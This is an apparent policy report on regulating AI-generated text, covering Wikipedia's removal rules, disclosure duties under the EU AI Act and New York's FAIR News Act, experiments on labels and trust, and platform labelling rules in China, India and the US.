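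Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers undo a prolific AI user's edits in bulk without reviewing each one, because checking them all would take far longer than making them took. This is allowed only if the editor has been blocked for AI use, has gone inactive or has consented, or if other editors have reached a consensus about that editor. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, others that were very likely AI-generated. If that editor is an article's only significant contributor, an administrator can delete the article if nobody objects within five days.

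Anyone can restore the text if they check it and its sources and take responsibility for it. This is in practice a responsibility test. Its advantage is that an honest editor whose work was removed by mistake can get it back without proving who wrote it. Making the person who restores the text do the checking seems fair for an encyclopaedia, but would be less fair for a student's essay.

The procedures for contesting a deletion can restore an article, but they don't clear the name of the person who wrote it. In the forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years' standing describes being falsely accused over an article they had mostly written. Complaints to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the foundation that runs the site had got nowhere. This account is one side of an unresolved dispute.

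Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia has also tried to prevent the problem. Text copied from a chatbot can carry hidden information about its source on the clipboard, even though the words themselves have no metadata. 林承志 reports that when someone pastes a long enough passage from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek, the visual editor offers to remove it and asks for a reason if they keep it. The check is easy to avoid, but it takes an honest editor a few seconds and involves no accusation. Schools could add a similar check to their submission forms.

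### Limiting the number of submissions

Sometimes editors receive more submissions than they can read, and no procedure for judging individual texts will solve that. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions on 20 February 2023, after receiving about 500 machine-written stories that month alongside 700 legitimate ones. It reopened in March. Closing stopped the machine-written submissions, but it also shut out honest writers, including unknown writers, who depend most on open submissions.

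In September 2023, Amazon limited authors who self-publish through its Kindle store to three new titles a day. That still allows 1,095 books a year, far more than any person could write, so the limit restrains only people who upload books on an industrial scale. It is this high so that a novelist can put a whole backlist on sale in a week. A determined seller can open more accounts, so the limit depends on the store's identity checks.

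Small magazines can set a much lower cap, since a limit of two stories per author per month will rarely inconvenience a human writer. The rule should also cover near-copies. ICLR found possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper, some perhaps paraphrased by a model, and promised severe consequences. Submission fees would also reduce the number of submissions, but they fall hardest on writers with little money.

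### Evidence from the writing process

When a school or publisher does need to decide about one person, the best evidence may come from how the text took shape.

| Evidence | What it can show | How someone could fake it | Cost to honest writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | When the text grew, and which parts arrived all at once | Copying out AI text by hand over several sessions | Reveals abandoned drafts and working hours; people who draft on paper have none |
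| Keystroke record | Typing pace, pauses, deletions and pasted passages | Retyping with invented corrections, or using software that imitates typing | Continuous recording; dictation and assistive software can look suspicious |
| Oral questioning | Whether the writer understands the text and can explain its choices | Studying the AI text beforehand | Hard on anxious people, people who stammer and second-language speakers |
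| Certificate of human authorship | That the writer made a promise somebody can hold them to | Lying | Little loss of privacy, but suspicion of writers without one |

Google Docs and Word can keep dated versions of a document automatically, which is why Stivers had a record to show. Grammarly Authorship, launched in 2024, records which passages the writer typed, pasted or generated with AI, and can replay how the document was written, but only once the writer switches it on. Neither version history nor Authorship can show what was open on another screen or that a chatbot supplied the outline.

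How strongly a missing version history suggests AI use depends on how many honest writers can produce one. Suppose 60% of honest students can produce a convincing history, and 30% of those who used AI can fake one. Producing a history then halves the odds that a student used AI. Failing to produce one raises the odds by a factor of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, which is too small an increase to justify a penalty. If the school asks everyone at the start of term to keep their drafts, and 95% of honest students can then produce a history, a missing one raises the odds fourteenfold. The school should make this request before it draws any conclusions from a missing history, and should exempt students who dictate or write by hand.

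Students should keep the edit histories of their essays and decide whether to show them. Routine collection would give the school a log of when each student works and every sentence they delete, in order to catch a minority who can evade the check by retyping AI text. Search histories would expose even more of people's private lives and are weak evidence of who wrote an essay.

A conversation is less intrusive. A teacher can ask why the essay uses one source and not another, or what a particular sentence means. A student who can't explain her own argument has a problem even if she wrote every word, so the conversation is useful whether or not she used AI. But it tests understanding rather than authorship, and a student who has studied a chatbot's essay may do well. Talking to 300 students for fifteen minutes each takes 75 hours. Schools that don't have the time could question everyone they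 have doubts about plus a random sample of the rest, so that being called in doesn't amount to an accusation.

Book publishers rarely watch anyone write, and mostly rely on the author's word. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, formalised this with its "Human Authored" certification. Authors who declare that a person wrote the book, apart from minor uses of AI such as spellchecking, may print the Guild's mark on it. The Guild lists certified books in a public database but doesn't test the prose. Authors must accept a licence to use the mark, so the Guild can act against a false declaration if somebody uncovers it. This makes the declaration easier to enforce than a statement on the author's own website.

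The mark is most useful to readers who care about authorship for its own sake and choose books on that basis. Shops and prize juries would be wrong to treat books without it as suspect, because many human writers will never apply for it. A publisher that wants the same assurance can write the promise into its contract, define the permitted uses of AI, and reserve the right to recover the advance if the author lied.

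## Requiring writers and publishers to disclose AI use

A book contract can include the author's promise to the publisher about how they worked, but readers never see the contract. A disclosure duty requires someone to tell readers too. The European Union has imposed this duty for certain published texts since 2 August 2026, under Article 50(4) of the AI Act. AI companies got a grace period to start marking the output of their older systems, but publishers got none. A publisher can avoid labelling a text by having a person check it, so the duty covers much less than it first appears to.

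### Who has to disclose, and for which texts

The duty falls on deployers, which for the council article means the news site. Under the European Commission's guidelines, neither the reporter nor a freelancer working under the site's control is a separate deployer. Someone who earns a regular income from her own newsletter is a deployer, but a resident who spends some of his spare time posting an AI-written complaint about the flats isn't. A site outside the EU has the same duty if it directs its articles at readers in the EU.

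The text must also meet three conditions. The deployer must have published it, meaning that a large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. It must aim to inform the public by communicating facts, knowledge or opinions. And it must concern a matter of public interest. The Commission defines this broadly, to include politics, public services, the courts, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be debated publicly.

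A listed company's report to investors, a weather warning and a lifestyle article about diets for a particular disease all qualify. An advertisement generally doesn't, unless it makes claims about something like health, safety or sustainability. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it doesn't qualify either. The council article clearly does, since one of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision.

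### Where the label goes

Readers must be able to see the label when they first come across the text, without clicking or using a special tool. A notice in the terms of use doesn't count. Under the EU's code of practice, the main element of the label is the capital letters "AI", either in the free EU icon or in an equivalent design. The label can go above the text, near the headline, or in a publication note at the beginning. A publisher may label only the part that AI wrote, such as a summary box above a reporter's own article.

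Labels on text are easily lost. If a resident quotes two sentences of the council article on a social network, the quote appears without the label. The resident is acting privately and has no duty to add one, and neither does the platform, which isn't a deployer. The code encourages publishers to work with platforms and other distributors to keep labels attached, but doesn't require it. A publisher could also put the label in the headline, which people usually share along with the link.

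### The exemption for reviewed text

A text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. Readers must be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

The Commission sets a fairly high standard for the review. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority. A spellcheck, a quick approval, an automated review or merely having an editorial policy is not enough.

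The exemption no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The table shows how the exemption applies to different versions of the council article.

| What happened to the model's draft | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| The editor checked the vote, names and quotations against the minutes and transcript, and the site says who is responsible | No |
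| The editor corrected a misspelt name, rewrote the opening and cut a paragraph, but checked no facts | Yes |
| A second AI system checked the facts, and the editor corrected the grammar | Yes |
| The editor checked everything, then a model rewrote the article for the site's newsletter | Yes, on the newsletter version |
| The editor checked everything, then software corrected a comma | Probably not |

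The second row describes the editing in the original example. The editor did real work, but the article needs a label unless she also checked the facts. The fourth row is the easiest to get wrong, because many publishing systems can automatically generate summaries, newsletters and translations once an article is finished, and the editor who approved the article may never see them.

The Act's wording is a better model for drafters than the code's. The Act exempts a text only if it has both been reviewed and has a responsible publisher. The code's section on labelling covers only texts that have neither. Read literally, that section leaves out a site with a named owner who checks nothing, although the Act plainly requires that site to label its articles.

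### Does the exemption leave anything of the duty?

The case against the exemption is that nearly every established publisher can make a claim to it that hardly anyone can check. Under the code, media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must write a review policy and name somebody responsible, but they don't have to document the review of any particular text. If a regulator asks about the council article a year later, the site can show its policy and have an editor say she checked the vote. Only publishers that admit to publishing unchecked AI text still have to label it, and the least scrupulous of them will ignore the rule.

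American newspapers provide some evidence that having an editor doesn't guarantee that articles are checked. Russell and colleagues reviewed 100 articles that Pangram's detector had classified as AI-generated and 100 it had classified as human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim of the kind models invent in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the others. Invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates were typical. The two groups weren't matched, and small local papers, which use AI more, may also have fewer people to catch mistakes of any kind. Still, if editors had checked these articles as the Commission describes, they should have caught many of the errors.

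The argument for the exemption is that a label on a properly checked article wouldn't help readers judge whether the vote was really 5–2, though it would tell them that a model chose many of the words, which some of them want to know. The exemption gives the site a reason to check the vote, and gives readers somebody to complain to if it is wrong. Without it, a newsroom that uses AI routinely would have to label much of what it publishes, and readers would soon stop noticing the labels.

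If the aim is accuracy, the exemption makes the right people responsible, but it doesn't help readers who want to know who wrote the text. Its main weakness is that it requires no evidence of the review, which would be easy to fix. For each AI-drafted text, a publisher could record who reviewed it, when, and against which sources, and show the record to the regulator only after a complaint. The record would have to leave out confidential sources, and some editors would object to any regulator asking for it, but the regulator needs some way to find out whether the review took place.

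### How often publishers disclose without being forced to

Russell and colleagues took 200 articles that Pangram had flagged as wholly or partly AI-generated, each from a different American newspaper, and looked for disclosure of AI use. They found it in only seven. Given the sample size, the true disclosure rate is probably between 2% and 7%. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two of the other 14 banned using it to produce content.

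These figures come from newspapers with no legal duty to disclose AI use, so they don't measure how well a duty would work. They also depend on a detector, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. In the full collection, 43% of the flagged articles were mixed. In some of those, AI may only have edited a reporter's prose, which many editors wouldn't think worth mentioning. Even so, disclosure was rare enough to conclude that most newspapers that use AI won't tell their readers unless they have to.

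A publisher may also not know that AI was involved. Between June and September 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives. A newspaper that only prints a politician's column has no authority over how she used AI, so under the EU's rule the deployer is probably the politician, not the newspaper. Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers ask contributors to declare their AI use when they submit a piece. Contributors could then be held responsible if their declarations turned out to be false.

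AI text can also reach readers inside a quotation. One article in the study appeared to be human-written except for a quotation about school grounds, which someone had probably generated with AI and sent to the reporter. She had no way to know, so no rule requiring newspapers to disclose AI use would have revealed it.

People in academic publishing also break explicit rules, as ICML's reviewers admitted in its anonymous survey. A journal that relies on authors' declarations should expect some declarations to be false.

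### Labels and persuasion

Labels might make readers more cautious about AI-written arguments, which is one reason to require them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024 (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Each participant read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

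The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the label made almost no difference:

| Comparison | Difference in support after reading | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | 0.1 points higher | 1.7 lower to 2.0 higher |
| AI label against human label | 1.0 point lower | 2.9 lower to 0.8 higher |

The first row matters most for policy because human-written text would normally carry no label. The result is still consistent with a label reducing support by up to 1.7 points, a little under a fifth of the messages' average effect. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the lack of a significant effect wasn't due to people overlooking or doubting the label. Older participants, however, responded less well to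 the AI label than to the human one.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to the EU's label. Participants read about an "expert AI model", which sounds more impressive than the letters "AI" beside a headline. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the messages could more easily persuade participants.

Other experiments have had different results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. In another, people considered an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The results probably differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People can rate an argument as weaker because a machine wrote it and still move towards its conclusion.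 Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in people's views, which is the better test of whether a label protects anyone from manipulation.

News may be different again, because readers must decide whether to believe a report, not only whether an argument is good. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes 2022 experiments by two of its authors, who concluded that people believe news less when they know generative AI produced it.

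### Labels and trust in the writer

Disclosing AI use reduces trust in the person or company that discloses it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people respond when others admit to using AI at work. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people, and trust fell in every experiment, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

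Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a law requiring everyone to disclose can't spare honest people this loss of trust. People who liked technology and thought AI accurate reacted less strongly, but they still trusted the discloser less. The researchers think trust falls because people see AI use as a less legitimate way to do the job. If so, the effect may shrink as AI use becomes normal, though nobody knows how fast.

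None of the three examples involves a news article, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to newspapers. Still, the finding about human review suggests that if a site labels an AI-drafted article, saying that an editor checked it may not protect the site's reputation. The EU's rule doesn't require the label if the site checks its drafts carefully.

Together with the persuasion experiment, these results suggest that labels may not stop manipulation, because a reader may think less of the writer and still be persuaded.

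### Honest users pay and silent users don't

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the AI use. That gives writers a reason to disclose, but only if they expect to get caught. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* describes a choice between a backlash now and the risk of a worse one later.

Suppose, for illustration, that a label costs the news site $50 per article in lost subscriptions and advertising, while exposure for hiding AI use would cost it $500. Hiding AI use is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If exposure also brought a $1,000 fine, the threshold would fall to about 3%. A legislator can therefore make disclosure the cheaper choice by raising the fine or the chance of exposure, or by reducing the cost of the label.

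Raising the chance of exposure requires detectors, whistleblowers or audits. A forensic detector can help identify which publishers to question, but it can't establish a breach of the EU's duty, because a flagged article may have had a proper review. Higher fines make careful publishers more likely to label everything or give up AI, while the operator of an anonymous site who can't be found ignores them.

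If honest publishers label their AI text and others don't, readers may come to assume that all unlabeled text is human-written. In 2024, only 39% of participants in the persuasion experiment who saw no label thought a person had written the message, while 31% thought an AI had and the rest were unsure. But nobody had told them to expect labels on AI text. Once a law requires labels, readers have more reason to infer that a person wrote unlabeled text.

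That inference would usually be a bad one. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles in the newspaper study. If 3.5% of those carried a disclosure, as in the sample of 200, the AI share among unlabelled articles would be 8.8%, so seeing no label should barely change a reader's mind about whether an article used AI. In the EU, the inference fails even if every publisher obeys the law, because AI text that a person has reviewed can lawfully appear without a label.

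The EU's label has a related fault. The law requires it only on text that nobody has properly reviewed, but the label's main element is just "AI". A conscientious site that labels its work voluntarily, as Tucson Daily Brief does by naming both the model and the editor, can therefore look the same as one that publishes whatever the model produces. Requiring the words "AI-generated, not checked by an editor" where they are true would be more informative. Some publishers would find that embarrassing enough to start checking, which is what the exemption is meant to encourage. Others would be more tempted to hide their AI use, so the wording would work only with some enforcement.

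### New York's news bill

No American state had a law on how newsrooms may use AI when R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* appeared in October 2026. New York has come closest. Its legislature passed the FAIR News Act with bipartisan support in June 2026, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*.

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous notice at the top of the page for news content that generative AI "substantially" created. The bill covers any such content accessible in New York, including weather, sports and entertainment reports, whether or not it is of public interest. The state's attorney general could seek a court order against a publisher and penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000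 for each later one.

The bill doesn't define "substantially", and its exemption is quite different from the EU's. Content needs no notice if it is eligible for copyright registration, which in the United States requires enough human authorship. The two exemptions can give opposite answers for the council article:

- If the editor checks every fact but changes only a few words, the article is exempt in the EU. In New York it may need a notice, because a person contributed little of the wording.
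- If the editor rewrites most of the article in her own words but checks nothing, it needs a label in the EU. In New York it is probably exempt.

For a rule meant to protect readers from false news, the EU's test is better, since human prose can be wrong and an article can qualify for copyright even if nobody verified the vote. The copyright test is also hard to apply, because American authorities decide case by case how much human authorship is enough. R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that newsrooms would have to answer that question for every article, and that many would label everything or stop using AI. Small newsrooms would have the most trouble because they can't afford lawyers. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* calls the exemption significant, but the association still opposes the bill.

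Supporters of the bill reasonably doubt that newsrooms can regulate themselves. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, points out that publishers can change their AI guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them. Earlier versions of the bill would have required human oversight of AI systems, according to Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). The legislature dropped that requirement and kept the one for labels. Human oversight would probably have done more for accuracy, although a state that told newsrooms how to edit would face even stronger free-speech objections.

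The bill's aims also conflict. Its findings mention false content and plagiarism, but they also declare a strong public interest in preserving "human news work". The loss of trust that a label causes is an unwanted side effect if the aim is to inform readers, but it helps if the aim is to protect journalists' jobs, because it makes AI articles less attractive to publish. Unless legislators choose between these aims, they can't judge whether a label that drives readers away has succeeded.

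Congress has concentrated on media other than text. The AI Labeling Act, which Senator Brian Schatz introduced in July 2026, would require disclosures on AI-generated images, video and audio, according to *Schatz introduces AI labeling bill* (Maui News, 2026).

As of 4 November, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had neither signed nor vetoed the FAIR News Act, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). She has until 31 December to decide. On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI services warn users that AI answers may be inaccurate. Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she objected that the bill applied to all generative AI regardless of context and might run into constitutional problems. The news bill is narrower, but it regulates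 the press, which American courts protect especially strongly.

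## Giving platforms duties over AI text

Many residents will find the council article through a social network or search engine, whether or not the news site labeled it. Legislators are tempted to make platforms identify AI writing because platforms can act on far more text than any editor can, but a platform usually receives only the text and an account name. Most laws that give platforms duties over AI content exclude plain text. China's law includes it, but relies on methods that work much better for files than for pasted text.

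### Six duties and what they need

| Duty | What the platform needs when text has no metadata |
|---|---|
| Keep existing marks | Leave the words unchanged, and carry any label over to translations and summaries |
| Check for marks | Access to each AI company's watermark detector, and posts long enough to test |
| Ask uploaders | A tick box |
| Label | A declaration, a watermark or a forensic detector's verdict |
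| Reduce reach | The same evidence, plus a notice to the writer, who can't otherwise see what happened |
| Remove | Evidence that would survive an appeal, which a detector score alone would not |

A platform's own "translate" button complicates keeping marks, because it replaces every word and so removes the watermark. Checking for marks is harder. If ten companies each have a watermark, a platform that carries 500 million posts a day has to run five billion tests a day, or about 58,000 a second. Most of those tests would be pointless, since few posts reach the EU code's 200-token threshold.

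A tick box for declaring AI-generated text works on a post of any length, but only honest users will tick it. If legislators also want the platform to verify the answer, they are in practice requiring it to use a forensic detector.

A mistaken label embarrasses the writer, who can at least see it and object. When a platform reduces a text's reach instead, a small business can lose customers without its owner ever finding out why.

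### What a 0.1% error rate means at scale

If people write 500 million posts a day on a platform, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag 500,000 of them as AI-generated.

Most of the platform's flags could still be correct. If models write another 50 million posts a day and the detector catches 90% of them, it correctly flags 45 million, and 99% of all flags are right. The platform could truthfully advertise that figure while mislabelling half a million people's posts a day. If all those writers appealed and each appeal took two minutes to review, the platform would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would have little evidence beyond the text the detector had already judged.

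At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who posts three times a day would have a two-in-three chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year, if errors were independent. In practice, the same people would be flagged repeatedly because the detector misclassifies their style. The 0.1% rate is also optimistic for posts of a sentence or two. A platform might reasonably use such a detector to choose accounts for closer inspection, but not to remove posts automatically.

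### China's labelling rules

China has gone further than any other country in giving platforms duties over AI text. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The translation in AGORA's database of AI laws, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), describes two kinds of label.

In China, AI services must add a visible label where their output might confuse or mislead the public. The mandatory national standard that accompanies the measures lists chatbots and writing tools among the typical cases, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. A label on text can be a phrase such as "AI-generated" or a superscript "AI", and can go at the beginning, middle or end. The service may instead display a notice beside the text or on the chat screen.

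Yu Yonghe, who heads the responsible bureau at China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, explained the superscript in a February 2026 article. He wrote that labels interfere more with reading than with looking at a picture, so the drafters borrowed the idea of the small "TM" beside a trademark (translated in Geopolitechs, *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, 2026).

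The hidden label is metadata in the file that identifies the content as AI-generated and records the service that produced it and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, because many small and medium-sized sites lack the technical skill to handle them, according to Yu.

This choice weakens the system for text. If the reporter's chat service displays its notice at the bottom of the screen, she can copy the draft without the notice or any metadata. If the service puts a superscript "AI" in the text, she can delete it with one keystroke. The measures prohibit "maliciously" deleting a label, but a platform that receives the text can't tell that it had one.

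She can also ask for a version without the visible label. The service may supply it if its user agreement makes clear that she is responsible for labelling, and if it keeps a log for at least six months. Some companies sell this option. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina gives paying customers output without a visible mark, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), the Oxford China Policy Lab's review of the first ten months.

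Anyone who posts AI content must declare it, and platforms must provide the means to do so. Platforms then sort what they receive into three categories and add a notice to each:

| Category | What the platform finds | What the notice tells readers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A hidden label in the file | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| Declared | No hidden label, but the user says it is AI-generated | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
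| Suspected | Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

Pasted text can't be in the first category, so even a resident who says a model wrote his post gets a notice that it "might be" AI-generated.

It is less clear whether platforms have to look for traces. OCPL describes active detection as a duty, while Yu writes that the system deliberately leaves detection optional, given what platforms can recognise. The wording of the measures fits Yu's account better, since the duty to label suspected content arises only once a platform has detected something. A platform that never looks therefore never incurs that duty, though it risks attention in the regulator's next enforcement campaign. Leaving detection optional is wise for text, because compulsory detection would produce wrong flags on the scale calculated above.

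### What ten months of enforcement achieved

According to official figures reported by Yu, AI services labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, and platforms including Douyin, Bilibili and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million. These preliminary totals combine text with other media. They also don't show how much AI content went unlabelled, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from them. In an official survey a month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. The survey apparently didn't test whether respondents recognised it correctly.

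OCPL found that AI-generated videos were still circulating without labels on the social network Rednote in February 2026, and on Rednote and WeChat in June, after repeated campaigns. One campaign dealt with 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, though by no means all of it was unlabelled AI content. By comparison, Rednote alone receives over 9 million posts a day.

Wrong flags are the main complaint about text. People on Rednote and Weibo report that platforms have marked their own writing as AI-generated when it followed popular templates. OCPL gives no count of these cases, so these reports can't establish an error rate, but one would expect a detector to misjudge formulaic human writing. A wrong flag can harm the writer, because Rednote warns that it will restrict the reach of undeclared AI posts and may suspend repeat offenders. Some wrongly flagged writers look for techniques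 to avoid the flag, and those techniques then help people who are hiding AI use.

China's standard requires the lettering on an image to be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. It sets no accuracy requirement for detection, and OCPL describes the official guidance on this as vague and non-binding. A country that copies these rules should set a maximum false positive rate before it sets rules for lettering size. China has shown that a government can get AI companies to label output in bulk within months. There is little evidence on whether platforms can then find unlabelled text, and most of it is discouraging.

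### Why other laws leave text out

| Law | Plain text covered? | Main platform duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Yes | Check metadata; label confirmed, declared and suspected content | In force since September 2025 |
| India's amended IT Rules | No | Ask uploaders, verify the answer, label | In force since February 2026 |
| California's SB 942 and AB 853 | No | Find origin data, show it to users, don't strip it | Platform duties due from January 2027 |
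| US AI Labeling Act | No | Display and keep machine-readable disclosures | Proposed in 2026 |

Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026) explains that India's October 2025 draft rules covered written content, but the final rules define synthetic information as "audio, visual or audio-visual". The ministry's published answers to questions confirm that this excludes pure text. A forged official letter can therefore fall under the new rules if it is posted as an image, but not if the same words are typed into a post. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* (2026) notes that platforms must still act on unlawful text under their older duties.

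The change matters because India's largest platforms must have users declare whether a post is synthetic before it appears, and must check the answer with technical measures, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. Under the draft's scope, these platforms would have had to run a forensic detector on every written post in India before publication.

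Even for images and video, the human-rights group WITNESS objects that India's rules require platforms to detect synthetic content but don't require the companies that build the models to mark it (*India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*, 2026). It also objects that users whose authentic footage is wrongly flagged have no right to a correction.

California's SB 942 requires large AI providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. AB 853 will also require platforms to look for data about a file's origin, show users what they find and not knowingly remove it. This applies only to data that follows a widely adopted industry standard, so platforms aren't expected to guess a file's origin. These rules don't help identify AI-generated text, because the standards attach information to files.

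The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) takes a similar approach. Platforms with at least 10 million monthly American users or over $1.5 billion in revenue would have to identify content that carries a machine-readable disclosure, and keep the disclosure attached when users share the content elsewhere. AI providers would have to ensure that platforms can detect their output, and help platforms comply. But the bill defines "digital content" as images, video and audio, and leaves text to a working group, which would recommend how to detect it and record its origin.

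Read literally, that definition also exempts text-only chatbots from the bill's requirement that chatbots identify themselves, which its drafters probably didn't intend. The requirement includes chatbots that post text publicly, but the bill defines a chatbot as a kind of "generative artificial intelligence system", and defines such a system as one that creates or modifies digital content. Drafters who exclude text from one duty should check every other definition that depends on the same term.

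Legislators had several reasons to leave text out. India's ministry presented its rules as a response to realistic synthetic audio and video, including deepfakes, which can imitate a person's face or voice in a way that a written post cannot. There was also no agreed technology for AI-generated text, which CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, gives as its example of content without standardised techniques. Nishith Desai Associates note that including text would have covered a vast amount of harmless writing that people had polished with AI. The American bill's inclusion of a working group suggests that its sponsors regard text as a problem to address later, rather than as harmless.

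They were right to make this exclusion for duties to keep and display marks, but it also means that none of these three laws would address the 500 invented letters of protest if their author posted them online.

### Making AI companies supply the detector

If platforms can't identify AI text on their own, regulators could require the companies that generate it to help. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, argue that a company should be allowed to release an AI generator to the public only if it demonstrates a reliable detector for that generator's output and makes the detector public. They report that the idea influenced the EU's AI Act. Pedreschi later co-chaired the drafting of the code of practice.

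They reason that a company can watermark or log its own output, while everyone else has to judge from the text alone. A general rule is necessary because a company that acts alone may lose customers. According to a press report they cite, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users in an OpenAI survey said they would use it less if its text were detectable and a rival's weren't.

Once reliable detectors exist, Knott and colleagues would require social networks to check every post and flag AI content. They suggest several further steps:

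- Show fewer people the posts of users who publish large amounts of AI content only to attract attention and advertising money, with a bigger reduction for bigger volumes.
- Remove sets of accounts that one person or group runs to push a single goal with AI content.
- Let users choose not to see AI content.
- Publish figures on how much AI content the platform carries, including changes around elections.
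- Warn users when detection isn't working, so that they don't take unlabelled posts for human ones.

Search engines would flag AI-written websites or rank them lower, and would omit from their results sites that publish a lot of AI content without disclosing it.

The proposal handles mistakes more carefully than most laws do. Knott and colleagues want to focus mainly on reducing false positives, which can damage a writer's reputation, and on checking whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. They also don't want a text to count as AI-generated just because a model tidied it up. They point out that an AI company can see the prompts, so it could leave the mark off where a person did much of the work. But that would make the rule easy to evade, because someone could generate a post with one model, paste it into another, ask for a tidy-up and receive unmarked text.

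Open-weight models are a bigger obstacle, and Knott and colleagues would prevent the open release of the most capable new ones. Such a ban would affect research, competition and security far more than it would affect labels on text, and it couldn't recall models people have already downloaded. A legislator should therefore have reasons for adopting it beyond making a detector work better.

The most practical objection is that many posts are too short for a watermark detector to be reliable, even if the AI company willingly supplies one. Knott and colleagues make the platforms' duties conditional on reliable detection, so their proposal doesn't yet justify compulsory labelling of short posts. It is much more convincing for long articles and for websites with hundreds of pages to test.

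So far, the EU requires AI companies to supply detectors, but the AI Act does not require platforms to use them. The companies may also restrict text detectors to verified experts. A modest next step would be to give large platforms access to text detectors for checking long articles, and to allow them only to label the articles that are flagged.

### Rules that ignore who or what wrote the text

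Platforms don't need an AI detector to remove a network of false accounts, one of the strongest measures Knott and colleagues recommend. If 500 accounts appear in the same week, from the same few devices, and all object to the same car park, a platform has good reason to act whether a model or people wrote the posts. Rewording each post defeats software that looks for copies, but it doesn't change when or where somebody opened the accounts.

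Rednote dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026, according to OCPL. Over 800,000 were accounts that AI registered and ran, posting and replying without a person, and fewer than 150,000 were fake posts written by AI. These figures count the company's actions and don't measure its accuracy, and OCPL notes that detection errors complicate the effort. Still, an account gives a platform more evidence to judge than a single post does, because it produces a long record of behaviour and a post may contain only twenty words.

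**Posting limits** make it more expensive to publish in bulk. Suppose a platform allows each account 20 posts a day. Publishing 50,000 posts a day then takes 2,500 accounts, while a person who posts three times a day is unaffected. If opening an account requires a phone number that costs a dollar, the campaign costs $2,500 to start, plus a dollar to replace each account the platform closes. That will stop many small swindlers, but not a government. Transport companies and emergency services sometimes have to post more than 20 times a day, so the platform needs a way to grant exceptions.

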